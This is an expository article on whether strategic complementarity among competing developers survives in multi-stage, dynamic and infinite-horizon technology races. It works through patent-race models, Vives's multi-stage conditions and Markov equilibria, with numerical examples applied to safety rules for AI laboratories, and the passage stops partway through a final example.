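# Whether strategic complementarity survives in multi-stage and dynamic technology races

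## One-shot complementarity and the concepts needed for longer races

In a technology race, several developers spend money and effort on the same discovery, and most of the reward goes to whoever gets there first. Economists have modelled such races mathematically since at least the 1970s, at first with patents in mind. Researchers in AI governance now use similar models to study how safety rules would change the behaviour of competing laboratories. In many of the simplest models, a developer that faces a faster rival does best to go faster itself. Economists call this strategic complementarity. Many policy arguments rely on it because it implies that a rule that slows one developer will slow the others too.

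Those models are one-shot, meaning that each developer picks a speed only once. Real races go on for years, and what a developer does this year changes the position from which everybody starts the next. Speeding up may therefore not be the best response to a faster rival in a longer race, even if it is in a one-shot model. The rival may get so far ahead that chasing it wastes money, or a developer may go fast now to make the others give up later.

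### Best replies and supermodular games

A best reply is the action that earns a player the most, given what the others are doing. Actions are strategic complements when a rival's higher action raises a player's best reply, and strategic substitutes when a rival's higher action lowers it. The prices of two competing shops are usually complements, because when one shop charges more, the other's most profitable price rises too. The outputs of two oil producers are usually substitutes, because extra barrels from one lower the price and make extra barrels from the other less profitable.

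Best replies slope upward when payoffs have increasing differences, meaning that the gain from raising one variable grows as another rises. If an extra unit of research effort always earns a laboratory more against a fast rival than against a slow one, the laboratory has no reason to try less hard against the fast one. For smooth functions, the condition is a non-negative cross-derivative. In a supermodular game, each player's payoff has increasing differences between its own actions and its rivals' actions. If a player chooses several things at once, such as staff and computing power, its payoff must also have increasing differences among those choices. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, found this structure in models of arms races, bank runs, technology adoption and R&D competition.

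An equilibrium is a set of actions in which every player is playing a best reply to the others. A supermodular game always has at least one, and it always has a smallest and a largest, called the extremal equilibria, which bound all the others. If every player starts at its lowest possible action and they all best-reply repeatedly, the actions can only rise, because best replies slope upward, and they settle at the smallest equilibrium. Starting from the highest actions gives the largest. If the two coincide, the equilibrium is unique, and Milgrom and Roberts showed that a wide class of learning processes also leads to it.

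Supermodularity also determines the direction in which equilibria move, a result economists call monotone comparative statics. If an outside change, such as a subsidy, raises the gain from a higher action for at least one player and lowers it for none, each player's action in the largest and smallest equilibria rises or stays the same. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in their survey *Strategic complementarity in games*, add that best-reply dynamics starting from any old equilibrium also lead upward after such a change.

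How far the equilibrium moves depends on the slope of the best reply. In *Games of Strategic Complementarities*, Vives (2007) models a large population of identical players who each respond to the average action. If an outside change would raise each player's action by d with the others' actions held fixed, the equilibrium action rises by d/(1 − s), where s is the slope of the best reply and is below 1 at a stable equilibrium. The multiplier, 1/(1 − s), is 2 when the slope is one half and about 1.11 when it is one tenth. The multiplier effect also operates when the change directly affects only one player, because that player's response shifts the others' best replies, and their responses shift the first player's again.

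Safety policy is mostly about slowing down, so it is useful to treat each racer's action as restraint, the reverse of speed, where more restraint means slower or safer development. If speeds are complements, so are restraints, because reversing both variables leaves the sign of the cross-derivative unchanged. A game has positive spillovers when each player's payoff rises as its rivals raise their actions. A race in restraint normally meets this condition, because racers gain from a rival's restraint. In a supermodular game with positive spillovers, the largest equilibrium is the best one for every player. If such a race has several equilibria, all the racers would prefer the one with the most restraint, though nothing guarantees that they reach it.

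Flipping the scale for only one of two players turns a game of substitutes into a supermodular one, so the theorems about existence and bounds still apply. But the implications for policy are much worse, because more restraint from one player goes with more speed from the other.

### The patent race of Lee and Wilde

A standard example of a race with complements comes from Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*. Each firm has a hazard h, the probability per unit of time that it makes the discovery, and pays for it with a running cost x that continues until somebody wins. The rivals' hazards add up to H, the winner collects a prize worth V, and everyone discounts the future at rate r. Leaving aside a fixed cost of entry, the firm's expected payoff is

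(hV − x)/(h + H + r).

The numerator is the firm's expected gain per unit of time while the race lasts, minus its spending. The denominator converts that flow into a present value. It includes h + H because the race, and the spending with it, ends at that rate.

Suppose the prize is worth 10 and a hazard rate of h costs a firm h² per unit of time. The firm's best reply is h = √((H + r)² + 10(H + r)) − (H + r), where H is its rivals' combined hazard rate and r is the discount rate. If the rivals speed up enough to raise H + r from 1 to 2, the firm should raise h from about 2.32 to about 2.90.

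An equivalent form of the condition makes the reason clearer. The firm raises its hazard until the marginal cost of doing so equals V minus its own payoff. Winning brings the prize V but ends the race, which was worth that payoff to the firm. Faster rivals lower the payoff (from about 5.37 to 4.20 in the example), so the firm gives up less by winning and has more reason to raise its hazard.

This game is not supermodular as it stands, because the cross-derivative of the payoff is negative at very low values of h. But the logarithm of the payoff, log(hV − x) − log(h + H + r), has a cross-derivative in h and H of 1/(h + H + r)², which is positive everywhere. Taking logarithms does not change which action is best, so the results carry over. Milgrom and Roberts use the same method on Jennifer Reinganum's model of an R&D race. Vives and Vravosinos report that it works for patent races under mild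 assumptions, and that each firm's research effort in the extremal equilibria then rises with the number of firms.

In the numerical example, each firm picks a higher hazard when it has more rivals. With r at 0.1, a lone firm picks a hazard of about 0.90. Two firms pick 3.37 each, three pick 4.01 and five pick 4.45. For two firms, repeated best replies starting from zero give 0.90, 2.32, 3.06, 3.29, 3.35 and eventually 3.37. Best replies from a high starting point fall to the same figure, so there is only one equilibrium.

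Suppose a safety rule raises research costs by 20 per cent for one of the two firms. If the rival kept its speed unchanged, the regulated firm would slow from 3.37 to 2.93. But the rival is now under less pressure and slows too, so in the new equilibrium the regulated firm runs at 2.91 and the unregulated rival at 3.25. If the rule covers both firms, both slow to 2.81. The one-shot policy intuition is that a measure that slows one developer takes pressure off the others, so they slow down as well, including those beyond the regulator's reach. Anything that speeds one developer up has the opposite effect.

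The theorems establish the direction of that knock-on effect but not its size. Here the unregulated firm slows by roughly a quarter as much as the regulated one. With five firms, the best-reply curve is much flatter because every firm is already close to the highest hazard rate worth paying for, so the knock-on effect is much weaker.

### What can reverse the result in a single round

Even with one decision to make, complementarity depends on details that look like bookkeeping. Lee and Wilde wrote their paper to revise an earlier model by Glenn Loury, in which firms pay the whole cost of research at the start. The payoff is then hV/(h + H + r) − x. A fast rival no longer saves the firm any money by ending the race early, and only makes it less likely that the outlay will pay off. Loury found that each firm invests less as the number of firms grows, which is the reverse of Lee and Wilde's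 result. The same prize and the same cost function give these best replies under the two conventions:

| H + r | Best h if the cost runs until someone wins | Best h if the firm pays at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.79 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 2.32 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 2.90 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 3.48 | 0.85 |

With payment at the start, the best reply rises slightly and then falls. *Robust Comparative Statics in Contests* (Gama and Rietzke, 2017) shows that this pattern holds generally in contests where a player's chance of winning equals its share of total effective effort. A player responds to stronger rivals with more effort only while its own effort exceeds their combined effort plus a constant, which corresponds to r. In a symmetric equilibrium, no player's effort is that high, so each player's effort falls or stays the same as more players join.

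Total effort usually still rises with more players, since more people are contributing. But it can fall under strong increasing returns to scale, where each further unit of effective effort costs much less than the last. In one of Gama and Rietzke's examples, total effective effort is 0.62 units with one player, 0.41 with two, and 0.32 with five. Vives and Vravosinos cite the published version, Gama and Rietzke (2019), *Monotone comparative statics in games with non-monotonic best-replies*, as a limit on the patent-race result.

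The contest behind that limit uses Loury's cost rather than Lee and Wilde's, so the reversal comes partly from when the players pay and only partly from the returns to scale. The logarithm argument holds for any cost function, so increasing returns alone do not make speeds substitutes when spending stops at the end of the race. Which cost convention fits a real developer is an empirical question. Salaries and rented computers look like running costs, whereas a data centre built in advance looks more like Loury's outlay.

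Rewarding the loser can also turn research speeds from complements into substitutes. *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) found that more rivals mean more research when patent protection is perfect, but that the opposite may hold when imitators earn a reward. Suppose the loser in Lee and Wilde's model collects an amount L. A faster rival then brings L sooner, which lowers the value of the race to the firm only if L is worth less than staying in. In a race of this form, speeds are complements exactly when that condition holds. It fails with a prize of 10, a discount rate r of 0.1 and L of 9, and the firm's best speed h falls from 0.69 to 0.62 as the rival's speed H rises from 1 to 2.

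### What changes when the past matters

Reinganum classed Lee and Wilde's model as static because each firm chooses a single number. Time passes in the model, but firms do not accumulate progress. The hazard depends only on current spending, so a firm that has searched for ten years without success is no closer to it than on the first day. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* argues that a patent game with such a technology is not a race, because no firm can ever pull ahead.

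A model in which firms can pull ahead needs a state, which is whatever the past leaves behind that affects present and future payoffs. In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski 2003), the state consists of each firm's knowledge stock. Research effort adds to a firm's stock, forgetting reduces it, and the chance of making the discovery depends on both current effort and accumulated knowledge. The model also needs a continuation value, the discounted payoff that a player expects from the next period on, as a function of the state. Doraszelski's model runs in continuous time, so the next period is the next instant.

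Write W for the continuation value and V, as before, for the prize. Doraszelski's firm raises its effort until the marginal cost equals

λ(V − W) + W₁,

where λ measures how much current effort adds to the chance of immediate discovery, and W₁ is the amount by which a little more knowledge of its own would raise W. The first term is the incentive from Lee and Wilde's race, the prize less the value of still being in the running. The second exists only because knowledge lasts. A better-informed rival normally lowers W, and that pushes the first term up, just as in the one-shot game. Its effect on W₁ can go either way, since a firm's own knowledge may become more valuable when the rival knows more (the firm is still in contention) or less valuable (it has probably lost). In Doraszelski's computed examples, a firm with a large stock of knowledge answers a stronger rival with more effort, and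 a firm with a small stock answers with less.

Another, more technical obstacle is that payoffs in a long race are sums of today's payoff and the continuation value. A sum of functions with increasing differences also has increasing differences, but the weaker, ordinal versions of the condition need not hold for a sum even when they hold for each term. Lee and Wilde's race satisfies only these weaker versions before one takes logarithms. A race can therefore have complements in every round without being a game of complements as a whole.

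Once a race has a state, the players' incentives depend on what they can react to. In an open-loop equilibrium, players commit at the start to a path over time and do not react to the state. For example, two laboratories might each sign a five-year contract for computing power on the first day and keep to it even if the other has a breakthrough in year two. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, strategies depend only on the current state and are best replies from every state, including those nobody expected to reach. The two laboratories would then look at both sets of capabilities every January before choosing the year's spending. This gives each laboratory a motive that it lacks in the open-loop case, which is to spend now in order to change what the other will choose later.

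In some races the distinction makes no difference. Reinganum let firms condition their effort on the date and on everyone's knowledge, and found an equilibrium in which they used only the date, so the two kinds of equilibrium coincided. They coincided because the model, like Lee and Wilde's, is memoryless, and Reinganum warned that the result would not hold for other probability distributions.

Whether a game is supermodular also depends on how its strategies are described. The arms race that Milgrom and Roberts analyse lasts many periods and is still supermodular if a strategy lists the stock of arms a country holds in each period, but not if it lists the additions to that stock. This is probably because a large stock this year makes a large stock next year cheaper to reach, whereas a missile built this year makes one built next year less necessary. The question of whether speeds remain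 complements is therefore incomplete until one specifies whether speed means a level of capability or a rate of investment.

There are also two kinds of complementarity. Contemporaneous complementarity means that a player's equilibrium value function has increasing differences in its own state and its rivals' states. Suppose a laboratory's place in the race is worth 4 if neither side has a strong model, 6 if only this laboratory has one, 1 if only the rival does, and 4 if both do. A strong model then adds 2 against a weak rival and 3 against a strong one, so the states are complements. If two strong laboratories would compete away most of the profit, reducing the last value to 2, a strong model adds only 1 against a strong rival, and the states are substitutes.

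Intertemporal complementarity means that a higher state of one player today raises the rival's state tomorrow. For example, if one laboratory doubles its computing cluster this year, the other sees this and has a bigger cluster next year than it otherwise would have. If the other laboratory instead decides that it has lost and cuts back, there is intertemporal substitutability.

Neither contemporaneous nor intertemporal complementarity implies the other. Vives and Vravosinos cite a duopoly model by Jun and Vives in which firms compete on price, so contemporaneous complementarity holds, but costly changes in output produce intertemporal substitutability. A regulator who slows one developer this year in the hope that the others will be slower next year is relying on intertemporal complementarity, which one-shot models cannot represent.

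## Races with a finite number of stages

The simplest race in which laboratories can respond to each other's earlier choices has two stages. For example, two laboratories could each decide how much computing power to build this year, observe what the other has built, and then decide how hard to push their research next year. Because the race has a known end, one can solve it backwards. After any pair of choices this year, the last stage is an ordinary one-shot game, and each laboratory can predict next year's outcome from its equilibrium. Substituting these outcomes into the payoffs leaves a one-shot game in this year's choices alone.

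Watanabe and Yamashita (2015), citing Vives, warn that a multi-stage game may lose its complementarity even if every stage has it. This loss comes from how the second stage enters the first-stage payoff.

### How later stages enter the first-stage payoff

Write w₁ and w₂ for the players' first-stage actions, and s₁ and s₂ for their second-stage actions. Player 1's payoff over the whole race is u₁(s, w), and s*(w) is the second-stage equilibrium that follows the first-stage actions w. (If the second stage has several equilibria, s* is always the largest or always the smallest.) Player 1's payoff as a function of the early actions alone is then

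V₁(w) = u₁(s*(w), w).

If player 1 raises w₁ a little, V₁ changes at the rate

∂u₁/∂w₁ + (∂u₁/∂s₂)(∂s₂*/∂w₁).

The first part is the direct gain. The rest is the value of influencing the rival's later action, which depends on player 1's early action and affects player 1's payoff. Player 1's own later action, s₁, also changes, but a small change in it has no first-order effect on player 1's payoff because player 1 already chooses s₁ optimally.

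Early actions are complements if this rate never falls as w₂ rises. Differentiating it with respect to w₂ gives the cross-derivative of V₁, which is a sum of seven terms:

| Name | Term | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | ∂²u₁/∂w₁∂w₂ | The rival's early action changes the direct gain from player 1's early action |
| Own follow-up | (∂²u₁/∂w₁∂s₁)(∂s₁*/∂w₂) | The rival's early action changes what player 1 does later, and so how useful player 1's early action will be |
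| Rival's follow-up | (∂²u₁/∂w₁∂s₂)(∂s₂*/∂w₂) | The same, through what the rival does later |
| Influence and the rival's start | (∂²u₁/∂s₂∂w₂)(∂s₂*/∂w₁) | The worth of moving the rival's later action depends on the rival's early action |
| Influence and own later action | (∂²u₁/∂s₂∂s₁)(∂s₁*/∂w₂)(∂s₂*/∂w₁) | That worth also depends on what player 1 does later |
| Curvature | (∂²u₁/∂s₂²)(∂s₂*/∂w₂)(∂s₂*/∂w₁) | It also depends on how high the rival's later action already is |
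| Leverage | (∂u₁/∂s₂)(∂²s₂*/∂w₁∂w₂) | The rival's early action changes how far player 1 can move the rival's later action |

A one-shot model contains only the direct effect. The other terms arise because the players will act again, and any of them can be negative.

### Conditions that preserve complementarity

*Strategic complementarity in multi-stage games* (Vives, 2009) gives conditions under which none of the seven terms is negative. Vives and Vravosinos summarise them for two stages. First, each player's payoff must have increasing differences in every pair of variables, including pairs from different stages. Second, the payoff must be increasing and convex in each rival's later action, where convex means that each further unit adds at least as much as the one before. Third, each player's later equilibrium action must be supermodular in the early actions, meaning that an increase in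 one player's early action raises that later action by at least as much when the other's early action is higher.

Increasing differences make the first five terms non-negative. The second stage is then a supermodular game in which higher early actions raise the gain from higher later ones, so s₁* and s₂* rise with w by monotone comparative statics. Each of these terms is therefore a product of non-negative numbers. If increasing differences fail for some pair, the terms that contain that pair's cross-derivative can turn negative. Later actions may also fall as early actions rise, which changes the sign of other terms.

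Convexity matters only for the curvature term. If the rival's later action has diminishing returns for player 1, this term is negative even if all the other conditions hold.

The sign of the leverage term depends on whether player 1 gains from the rival's later action and whether a higher early action by the rival increases player 1's leverage over that later action. Suppose player 1 gains from the rival's later action, but that action grows only with the square root of the players' combined early actions. Raising the combined total from 1 to 2 adds 0.41 to the rival's later action, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.24. A higher early action by the rival therefore leaves player 1 with less leverage, so the term is negative. The term is also negative if leverage grows but player 1 loses from the rival's later action.

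A race usually meets the requirement that payoffs increase in the rival's later action if actions are measured as restraint, but normally fails it if they are measured as speed. Switching from speed to restraint also changes the requirement on later actions. Later restraint must then be supermodular in early restraint, which is the same as later speed being submodular in early speed. Relabelling the actions therefore cannot change the sign of the leverage term or affect the curvature term.

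The requirement on later actions is also the hardest to check, because it concerns an equilibrium rather than a payoff function. Working out how s₂* curves in the early actions generally takes third derivatives of the payoffs, which are hard to judge from economic intuition. Quadratic payoffs avoid the problem because they make best replies linear (as long as no player hits a limit), so the leverage term is zero.

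### A reversal that depends on the discount factor

Suppose two firms first invest in lowering their production costs and then compete by choosing how much to produce, a form of competition that economists call Cournot. Firm 1's first-stage payoff is 0.4w₁w₂ − 2w₁². The investments are complements at this stage, perhaps because both firms draw on the same pool of suppliers. The later profit is (1 + w₁ − w₂/2)², which rises with the firm's own investment and falls with the rival's. With discount factor d, the whole payoff is

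0.4w₁w₂ − 2w₁² + d(1 + w₁ − w₂/2)².

Setting the derivative with respect to w₁ to zero gives the best reply

w₁ = [2d + (0.4 − d)w₂]/(4 − 2d),

whose slope is (0.4 − d)/(4 − 2d). If the future counts for nothing, the slope is +0.10 and the investments are complements, as in the one-shot game. The slope reaches zero at d = 0.4, and at d = 0.9 it is about −0.23. Nothing about the first stage has changed. The firms simply care more about a later stage in which a rival's investment makes their own less valuable.

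The decomposition shows that the minus sign arises because the rival's investment reduces firm 1's later output. The profit formula fits a market in which each extra unit sold lowers the price by 4/9 and firm 1 sells 1.5(1 + w₁ − w₂/2) units. Each unit of investment by the rival therefore lowers firm 1's later output by 0.75, so any saving per unit that firm 1 has achieved applies to 0.75 fewer units. This makes the own follow-up term −0.75d. Each unit of investment by firm 1 also lowers the rival's output by 0.75, which raises the price by 1/3. Firm 1 earns that increase on 0.75 fewer units, which reduces its value by 0.25, so the term for influence and own later action is −0.25d. The remaining terms are zero, so adding the direct effect of 0.4 gives 0.4 − d.

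For a regulator, the direction of the rival's response matters more than its size. At d = 0.9, each firm invests 0.667 in equilibrium. If a cap cuts firm 1's investment to 0.567, the rival raises its own to 0.689, which offsets almost a quarter of the reduction. At d = 0.2, the same cut of 0.1 would lead the rival to invest less too, but only by about 0.006. A one-shot model fitted to the first stage would predict the direction of the rival's response correctly for impatient firms but not for patient ones.

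A second stage can also make early investments more complementary. Suppose that 80 per cent of each firm's cost reduction leaks to its rival, through published results or staff who change jobs. The later profit becomes (1 + 0.6w₁ + 0.3w₂)², and the slope at d = 0.9 is about +0.22, more than double the one-shot figure. The firms' outputs are still substitutes in the second stage, so this game fails Vives's conditions, yet its early investments are complements. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In this market, the second stage makes early investments more complementary if more than half of each cost reduction leaks, and less complementary if less than half does.

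Vives and Vravosinos describe a related duopoly in which firms first pay for better information about uncertain demand and then compete. The firms' information purchases are complements if the later competition is supermodular and substitutes if it is submodular. Susan Athey and Armin Schmutzler found that investments are substitutes in a range of standard oligopoly models, so the Cournot example is not an isolated case.

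### A reversal with complements in every pair

Diminishing returns alone can make early actions substitutes, even when later actions are not. This can happen even in races where laboratories respond to each other's caution with more caution.

Let the actions be amounts of safety work, a form of restraint. Early safety work by either laboratory produces methods that both can use, so a unit of later safety work earns its owner w₁ + w₂. Doing s₁ units of it costs s₁²/2. Laboratory 1 also benefits from the rival's later safety work by 4s₂ − s₂², which rises until s₂ reaches 2, with each unit worth less than the one before. The full payoff is

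0.4w₁w₂ − 2w₁² + d[(w₁ + w₂)s₁ − s₁²/2 + 4s₂ − s₂²].

This payoff has no negative cross-derivatives, and a laboratory gains from its rival's safety work over the relevant range. Each laboratory's best later choice, w₁ + w₂, is linear and so meets the supermodularity requirement, and convexity is the only requirement that fails.

The direct effect is again 0.4. The own follow-up term is +d, because the rival's early work leads laboratory 1 to do more later, when its own early methods will be useful. But the curvature term is −2d, so the total is again 0.4 − d. Above d = 0.4, more early safety work by one laboratory leads the other to do less. At d = 0.9, the slope of the best reply is about −0.10.

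This is a kind of free-riding. One reason to do safety work early is that it encourages the rival to be careful later. If the rival has already done plenty of safety work, it will be careful anyway, and making it slightly more careful brings little benefit.

If the laboratories committed to both years' safety work at the start, as in an open-loop equilibrium, this would not occur. The rival's later work would be fixed, so its diminishing returns would play no part in the choice of early work. The slope at d = 0.9 would be about +0.42. In general, a multi-stage race with commitment is just a one-shot game in which each action has several components, and increasing differences are enough to make it supermodular. The requirements of convexity and supermodular later actions are the price of letting players react to what they see. (Commitment is no blessing in this example, though. Neither laboratory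 does any early safety work in equilibrium, because influencing the other was the main reason to start.)

### More than two stages

With more stages, one works backward from the last stage to the first, at each step including each player's continuation value in their payoff for the stage before. Vives and Vravosinos note that the two-stage result extends in this way to games with any finite number of stages in which players observe earlier actions. The players' value functions are then supermodular, so contemporaneous complementarity holds, and each stage's equilibrium actions rise with the state.

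A race with several stages has more conditions for strategic complementarity, because they have to hold at every stage. *Strategic complementarity in multi-stage games* requires the law of motion, which turns today's state and actions into tomorrow's state, to be increasing and supermodular. It also requires each stage's equilibrium to be continuous and supermodular in the state, along with convexity conditions throughout.

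A single stock shows why. Suppose a stock k and an action a produce next year's stock f(a, k), which has a continuation value of W(f(a, k)). The cross-derivative in a and k is

W″·(∂f/∂a)(∂f/∂k) + W′·∂²f/∂a∂k.

A supermodular law of motion makes the second part non-negative if the stock is valuable. The first part is non-negative only if W is convex. If this year's additions are added to the existing stock, the second part is zero, so complementarity depends entirely on whether W is convex. With a continuation value of 10√f, for example, adding one unit to a stock of 1 is worth 4.1, while adding one to a stock of 4 is worth only 2.4, so stock and investment are substitutes.

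Each step of the backward induction must therefore produce a value function that is increasing, convex and supermodular, or the theorem does not apply to the preceding stage. A failure in the last year of a ten-year race can affect incentives in all the earlier years. Positive terms elsewhere may outweigh it, but the theorem no longer guarantees anything about those years.

Watanabe and Yamashita (2017) point out that multi-stage games, however short, need further assumptions to guarantee an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. They give a sufficient condition for games with complements in each stage and a finite number of actions, states and periods, and apply it to an oligopoly in which firms invest and compete on price. Laurent Curtat's theorem for games without a fixed end also uses a one-shot game whose payoffs include continuation values, but these must be found without a last stage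 to start from.

### Complementarity between complete plans

Vives's method deals with one stage at a time, after solving for everything that follows. A more ambitious approach is to treat the players' whole strategies as possible complements. A strategy in a multi-stage game specifies an action for every situation that might arise, including situations that the strategy itself would prevent. One strategy is higher than another if it prescribes at least as high an action in every situation. If a higher strategy by one player always raises the other's best strategy, the standard results on games with complements ought to apply without analyzing each stage separately.

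*Extensive-form games and strategic complementarities* (Echenique 2000, published as a journal article in 2004) proves that the main result for one-shot games with strategic complementarities also holds for extensive-form games, which are described move by move. The result concerns subgame-perfect equilibria, which are sets of plans that are best replies to each other from every point in the game. This requirement excludes equilibria that rest on threats nobody would carry out. In an extensive-form game with strategic complementarities, the subgame-perfect equilibria form a non-empty complete lattice. This means that at least one exists, there is a largest and a smallest, and for any group of equilibria there is a lowest equilibrium above them all and a highest one below them all. The proof constructs a mapping from plans to plans whose fixed points are exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria.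 This mapping plays the role that best replies play in a one-shot game.

The trouble is that few games qualify. Echenique described them, with evident surprise, as "a very restrictive class of games".

Feng and Sabarwal (2020), in *Strategic Complements in Two Stage, 2x2 Games*, worked out how restrictive the class of games with strategic complements is in the smallest interesting case. Two players each choose a low or high action, see the result, and then choose again. Each of the four first-stage results leads to a different second-stage game, so there are 16 final outcomes and 32 payoffs.

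In their main example, each of two firms keeps an old technology or invests in an expensive new one, and then produces a little or a lot. Keeping the old technology and producing little are the low actions. The table shows firm 1's total payoff over both stages, and firm 2's payoffs are symmetric.

| First stage | Both produce low | Only firm 2 produces high | Only firm 1 produces high | Both produce high |
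|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the old technology | 18 | 17 | 8 | 3 |
| Only firm 2 invests | 6 | 5 | 14 | 15 |
| Only firm 1 invests | 2 | 7 | 10 | 16 |
| Both invest | 4 | −4 | 1 | 13 |

If neither firm invests, each firm does best by producing low output whatever the other does. If exactly one invests, each does best by producing high output whatever the other does. If both invest, each wants to match the other's output. Each firm's best plan rises with the other's plan. The game has two subgame-perfect equilibria, and in both the firms keep the old technology, produce low output and earn 18 each. The equilibria differ only in what the firms would have done if both had invested.

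Yet the game does not meet Echenique's definition, which uses ordinal versions of supermodularity. Under these, only the direction of a change in payoff matters, not its size. One of them, quasisupermodularity, requires that if raising some parts of a plan increases the payoff when the other parts are low, it also does so when the other parts are high. Suppose firm 2 invests and always produces low. If firm 1 keeps the old technology, it earns 14 instead of 6 by planning to produce high when only firm 2 has invested. If firm 1 also invests, that situation never arises, so the same change to its plan has no effect. Firm 1 earns 4 either way, which violates quasisupermodularity.

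Almost every two-stage game has this problem, as the proof in Feng and Sabarwal (2019), an earlier version of the same paper, shows. By the argument just given, quasisupermodularity means that firm 1 cannot gain from producing high after only firm 2 has invested. The other ordinal condition, single crossing, requires that if a higher plan does at least as well as a lower one against a low rival plan, it also does at least as well against a high rival plan. The two plans here, producing high or low after only firm 2 has invested, tie against a rival that keeps the old technology, again because that case never arises. So against a rival that invests, producing high must do at least as well as producing low. Both conditions can hold only if firm 1 is indifferent. The same reasoning applies after only firm 1 has invested, so each player must be indifferent between its actions in two of the four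 second-stage games.

The payoff conditions require exact ties, so the set of games that satisfy them has measure zero among all two-stage games of this size, in the same sense that a line has no area. In one-shot 2×2 games, by contrast, the payoff conditions hold on a set of infinite measure. Feng and Sabarwal also show that adding the mirror-image conditions for strategic substitutes still leaves a set of measure zero. The conditions are more restrictive with three players, because each must be indifferent in six of the eight second-stage games.

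They reply to Echenique that the payoff conditions are much stronger than necessary. The purpose of complementarity is to have best replies increase, and the set of games in which they do has infinite measure. If best replies also increase within each second-stage game, the subgame-perfect equilibria still form a complete lattice. Vives and Vravosinos accept this and call the broader class of games significantly richer.

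The class of such games is richer, but it may still be a tiny share of the whole, because infinite measure means only that the class covers an unbounded region with some thickness. Feng and Sabarwal's exact conditions for games without ties are demanding. For each early action by the rival, player 1 must have one combination of early and later actions that beats every alternative, whatever the rival plans to do later. The later action must be low if the rival started low and high if the rival started high. The early action must be always low, always high, or the same as the rival's.

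If all 32 payoffs are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the chance that a given combination wins in this way against a given first move is 1 in 24. Three of the possible pairs of winning combinations are acceptable, so a player's best replies increase with probability 3/24², or 1 in 192. They increase for both players in about one game in 37,000, compared with 9 in 16 one-shot 2×2 games with payoffs drawn the same way. This suggests that increasing best replies between complete plans should not be expected by default and have to be established for a particular race, although real payoffs are not random draws and races may well have structure that makes increasing best replies more likely.

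The technology game meets the conditions by a margin of one. Against a rival that keeps the old technology, firm 1 earns at least 17 by also keeping it and producing low, and at most 16 by investing. Against a rival that invests, firm 1 earns at least 14 by keeping the old technology and producing high, and at most 13 by investing. Raising the 16 in the table to 18 removes the property. Firm 1 then does best to invest if its rival keeps the old technology and always produces high, but to keep the old technology if its rival invests and always produces high.

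The conditions also leave little of what people usually mean by a race, because the rival's first move is the only one of the rival's moves that affects a player's best plan. In the technology game, even that first move does not affect whether firm 1 invests.

Folding back the second stage, as in Vives's method, gives weaker support for complementarity in the same game. If both firms would produce high after both had invested, investing lowers firm 1's payoff by 2 whether its rival keeps the old technology (16 against 18) or invests (13 against 15). If both would produce low, investing still lowers firm 1's payoff by 2 when its rival keeps the old technology, but by 11 when its rival invests (4 against 15). The early investments are then substitutes in payoff terms, though this does not affect behaviour because investing always lowers the firm's payoff. With a subsidy of 5 for investing,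 firm 1 would invest only if its rival did not. Complete plans can therefore be complements even when a modest change in policy would make the early choices strategic substitutes.

### Private information and three periods

So far the players have known each other's payoffs, but laboratories usually do not know how capable or well funded their rivals are. In games with this kind of private information, economists look for equilibria in monotone strategies. A player's private information is called its type, and a strategy is monotone if higher types take higher actions. In a one-shot game, supermodular payoffs and independent types are enough to guarantee such an equilibrium.

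Vives and Vravosinos report that Jeffrey Mensch extended the theory to dynamic games in 2020 and found conditions under which monotone equilibria exist there too. These conditions are much more restrictive because the argument requires monotone best replies. Once a game has at least three periods, supermodular payoffs and independent types no longer guarantee that best replies are monotone.

The likely reason is that a player's own actions affect what it can learn from its rival's. Suppose a laboratory picks a speed in year one, its rival responds in year two, and the laboratory moves again in year three. The rival's speed equals its hidden strength plus the laboratory's speed in year one. If the laboratory started at 0.2 and sees a response of 1.2, it concludes that the rival's strength is 1.0. If it started at 0.6 and sees the same response, it attributes more of that response to its own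 fast start and puts the rival's strength at 0.6. A laboratory that wants to go faster against stronger rivals will then go slower in year three after a fast start than after a slow one, even though the rival's speed was the same. This cannot happen with only two periods, because by its last move the laboratory has seen only the rival's opening move, which was not a response to anything.

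## Races without a fixed end: theorems on monotone Markov equilibria

A race without a fixed end has no last stage from which to work backwards, so economists start with a guess about what each possible state will be worth to the players next period. If the players expect those values, the current period is a one-shot game whose payoffs include them. Solving that game gives the value of each state today, which becomes the next guess.

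Write s for the current state, a for everyone's actions, u for a player's payoff this period and δ for the discount factor. If v(s′) is the guess about what state s′ will be worth next period, the player's payoff in the one-period game is

u(s, a) + δE[v(s′) | s, a],

where E is an average over the states that may follow. The method is to find an equilibrium of this game for every s, record each player's payoff there as the new v(s), and repeat. If v stops changing, the players' expectations are correct, and their actions form a Markov perfect equilibrium of the endless race. This equilibrium is stationary, meaning that the players follow the same rule in every period.

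A one-period game can establish an equilibrium of an infinite one because a player who cannot gain by departing from the rule for one period cannot gain by departing for longer. In *Stochastic Games in Economics and Related Fields*, Amir derives this from the theory of dynamic programming and adds that a Markov equilibrium remains an equilibrium if players may also react to the whole history of play. Reacting to history can also support other equilibria, for example through threats to punish a defector, but the theorems below do not cover those.

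A fishing model by Levhari and Mirman, which Amir's survey describes, can be solved by hand. Two countries fish from the same stock z, and each country's payoff is the logarithm of its catch. Next year's stock is the fish left over raised to the power α. In the last year, each country takes half the stock. With one more year to come, and αδ equal to 0.5, where δ is the discount factor, each takes 40 per cent. The share falls to 36.4 per cent with two more years to come and 34.8 per cent with three, and it approaches one third, the share in the stationary equilibrium, as more years are added.

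In this model, each country catches more when the stock is larger, but catches within a year are strategic substitutes because a fish one country takes is unavailable to the other. An action that rises with the state is therefore not evidence of strategic complementarity. The theorems below assume complementarity and derive from it that actions rise with the state.

### Why complementarity in each period's payoff is not enough

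The payoff in the one-period game above has two parts, and increasing differences in u do not guarantee increasing differences in the sum. A race can therefore lose the complementarity that its stages have, a risk that Watanabe and Yamashita (2017) address in *Existence of a Pure Strategy Equilibrium in Markov Games with Strategic Complementarities*.

Suppose two laboratories each decide whether to run a safety project this year. A project adds 1 more to its owner's payoff this year if the other laboratory also runs one, so the projects are complements within the year. Each project also has an independent 40 per cent chance of finding a fix that both laboratories can use from next year on, so running two projects raises the chance of finding it to 64 per cent.

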